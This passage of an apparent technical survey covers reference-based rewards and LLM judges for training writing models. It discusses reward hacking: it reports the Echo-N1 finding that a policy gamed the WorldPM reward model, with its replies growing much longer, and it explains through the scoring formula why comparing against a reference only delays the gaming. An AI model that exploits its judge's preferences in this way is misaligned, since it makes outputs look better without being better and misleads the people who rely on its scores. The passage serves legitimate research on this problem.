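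The full method starts with an easy reference for each prompt and replaces it with a better one whenever the policy beats it. Training this way raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on three writing benchmarks from 84.04 to 87.29, while SFT on references from the same data left it at 84.07. The trained model also passed GPT-4o, which wrote some of the references and scored 85.60. Language models graded all three benchmarks and may share the judge's preferences. But replacing the judge with DeepSeek-V3 in the Qwen experiment made little difference, and people preferred the trained models to the best SFT models on a sample of 100 prompts.

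*Writing-Zero* (2025) drops the outside author. A fixed reference becomes too easy to beat as the policy improves, so the method randomly picks one of the policy's current answers and compares the rest of the group with it. This keeps the comparison suitably difficult, but the reference no longer provides information that the policy lacks.

### What replaces the ceiling

If an answer can win by being better than the reference, the reward depends on what the judge counts as better. Suppose the reference dates a treaty to 1648, and the policy writes a more elegant account that gives the date as 1658. An equivalence judge would reject the account because the dates differ. A judge asked to pick the better text might choose it, especially if the judge can't identify the correct date. The policy can then improve only as far as the judge can recognize improvement, and it can also learn to exploit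 the judge's preferences.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model for emotional conversation, where no reply is objectively correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references, and the researchers deliberately chose replies rated 3 out of 5. The policy earned a point for empathy when a judge the researchers had trained rated its reply better than the reference.

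To test whether the comparison prevents gaming, they used a different reward model, the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM. When WorldPM scored each reply by itself, the policy began to game it after about 3,000 samples. Rewards rose quickly, and replies became much longer. When the reward was instead WorldPM's estimate of the chance that the reply was better than a fixed reference, the same signs still appeared, but later, after about 4,000 samples.

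The mathematics suggests why. Such a chance usually depends on the difference between the two texts' scores:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y^*) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(y) - s(y^*))}}.$$

The reference's score is the same for every answer in a group, so the comparison doesn't change which answer ranks first. If WorldPM gives longer replies higher scores, the longest reply still ranks first. The formula does reduce the benefit of raising a score that is already above the reference, since a reply that scores 3 points above it has a 95% chance of winning and one that scores 6 points above has 99.8%. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify such small differences. A yes-or-no reward treats both replies the same, which may be why it delayed the gaming further in the researchers' tests.

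The quality of the judge made more difference. With their own judge, Zhang and colleagues saw rewards rise steadily without the sudden jump. Yet WorldPM had chosen the better reply in 98.0% of test pairs, compared with 93.3% for their judge, which got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly with the replies in both orders. WorldPM scored higher on the test but was easier to game, and Huang and colleagues found the same pattern among the judges they compared.

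Whether a judge can help a policy surpass the reference author depends on whether recognizing a better answer is easier than writing one. It often is for a proof or a short summary, but Zouhar and colleagues argue that judging an expert translation often takes as much skill as producing it. A model that doesn't realize the nurses in a passage are men may well overlook the same mistake in another model's translation. Their solution is to have the person who contributes an example also write down what to check, such as whether the word for "nurse" is feminine. A judge can check this even if it couldn't have translated the sentence correctly.

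The same idea could restore some of what a reward for beating the reference gives up. The judge could first check the facts the reference author considers essential, then compare quality only among answers that get them right. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a milder version, in which the judge compares the policy's text with the reference on written criteria, including whether it covers the information the prompt requires. Training with this reward raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's WritingBench score from 80.71 after SFT to 82.22. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the criteria, so they can still omit anything it failed to consider.
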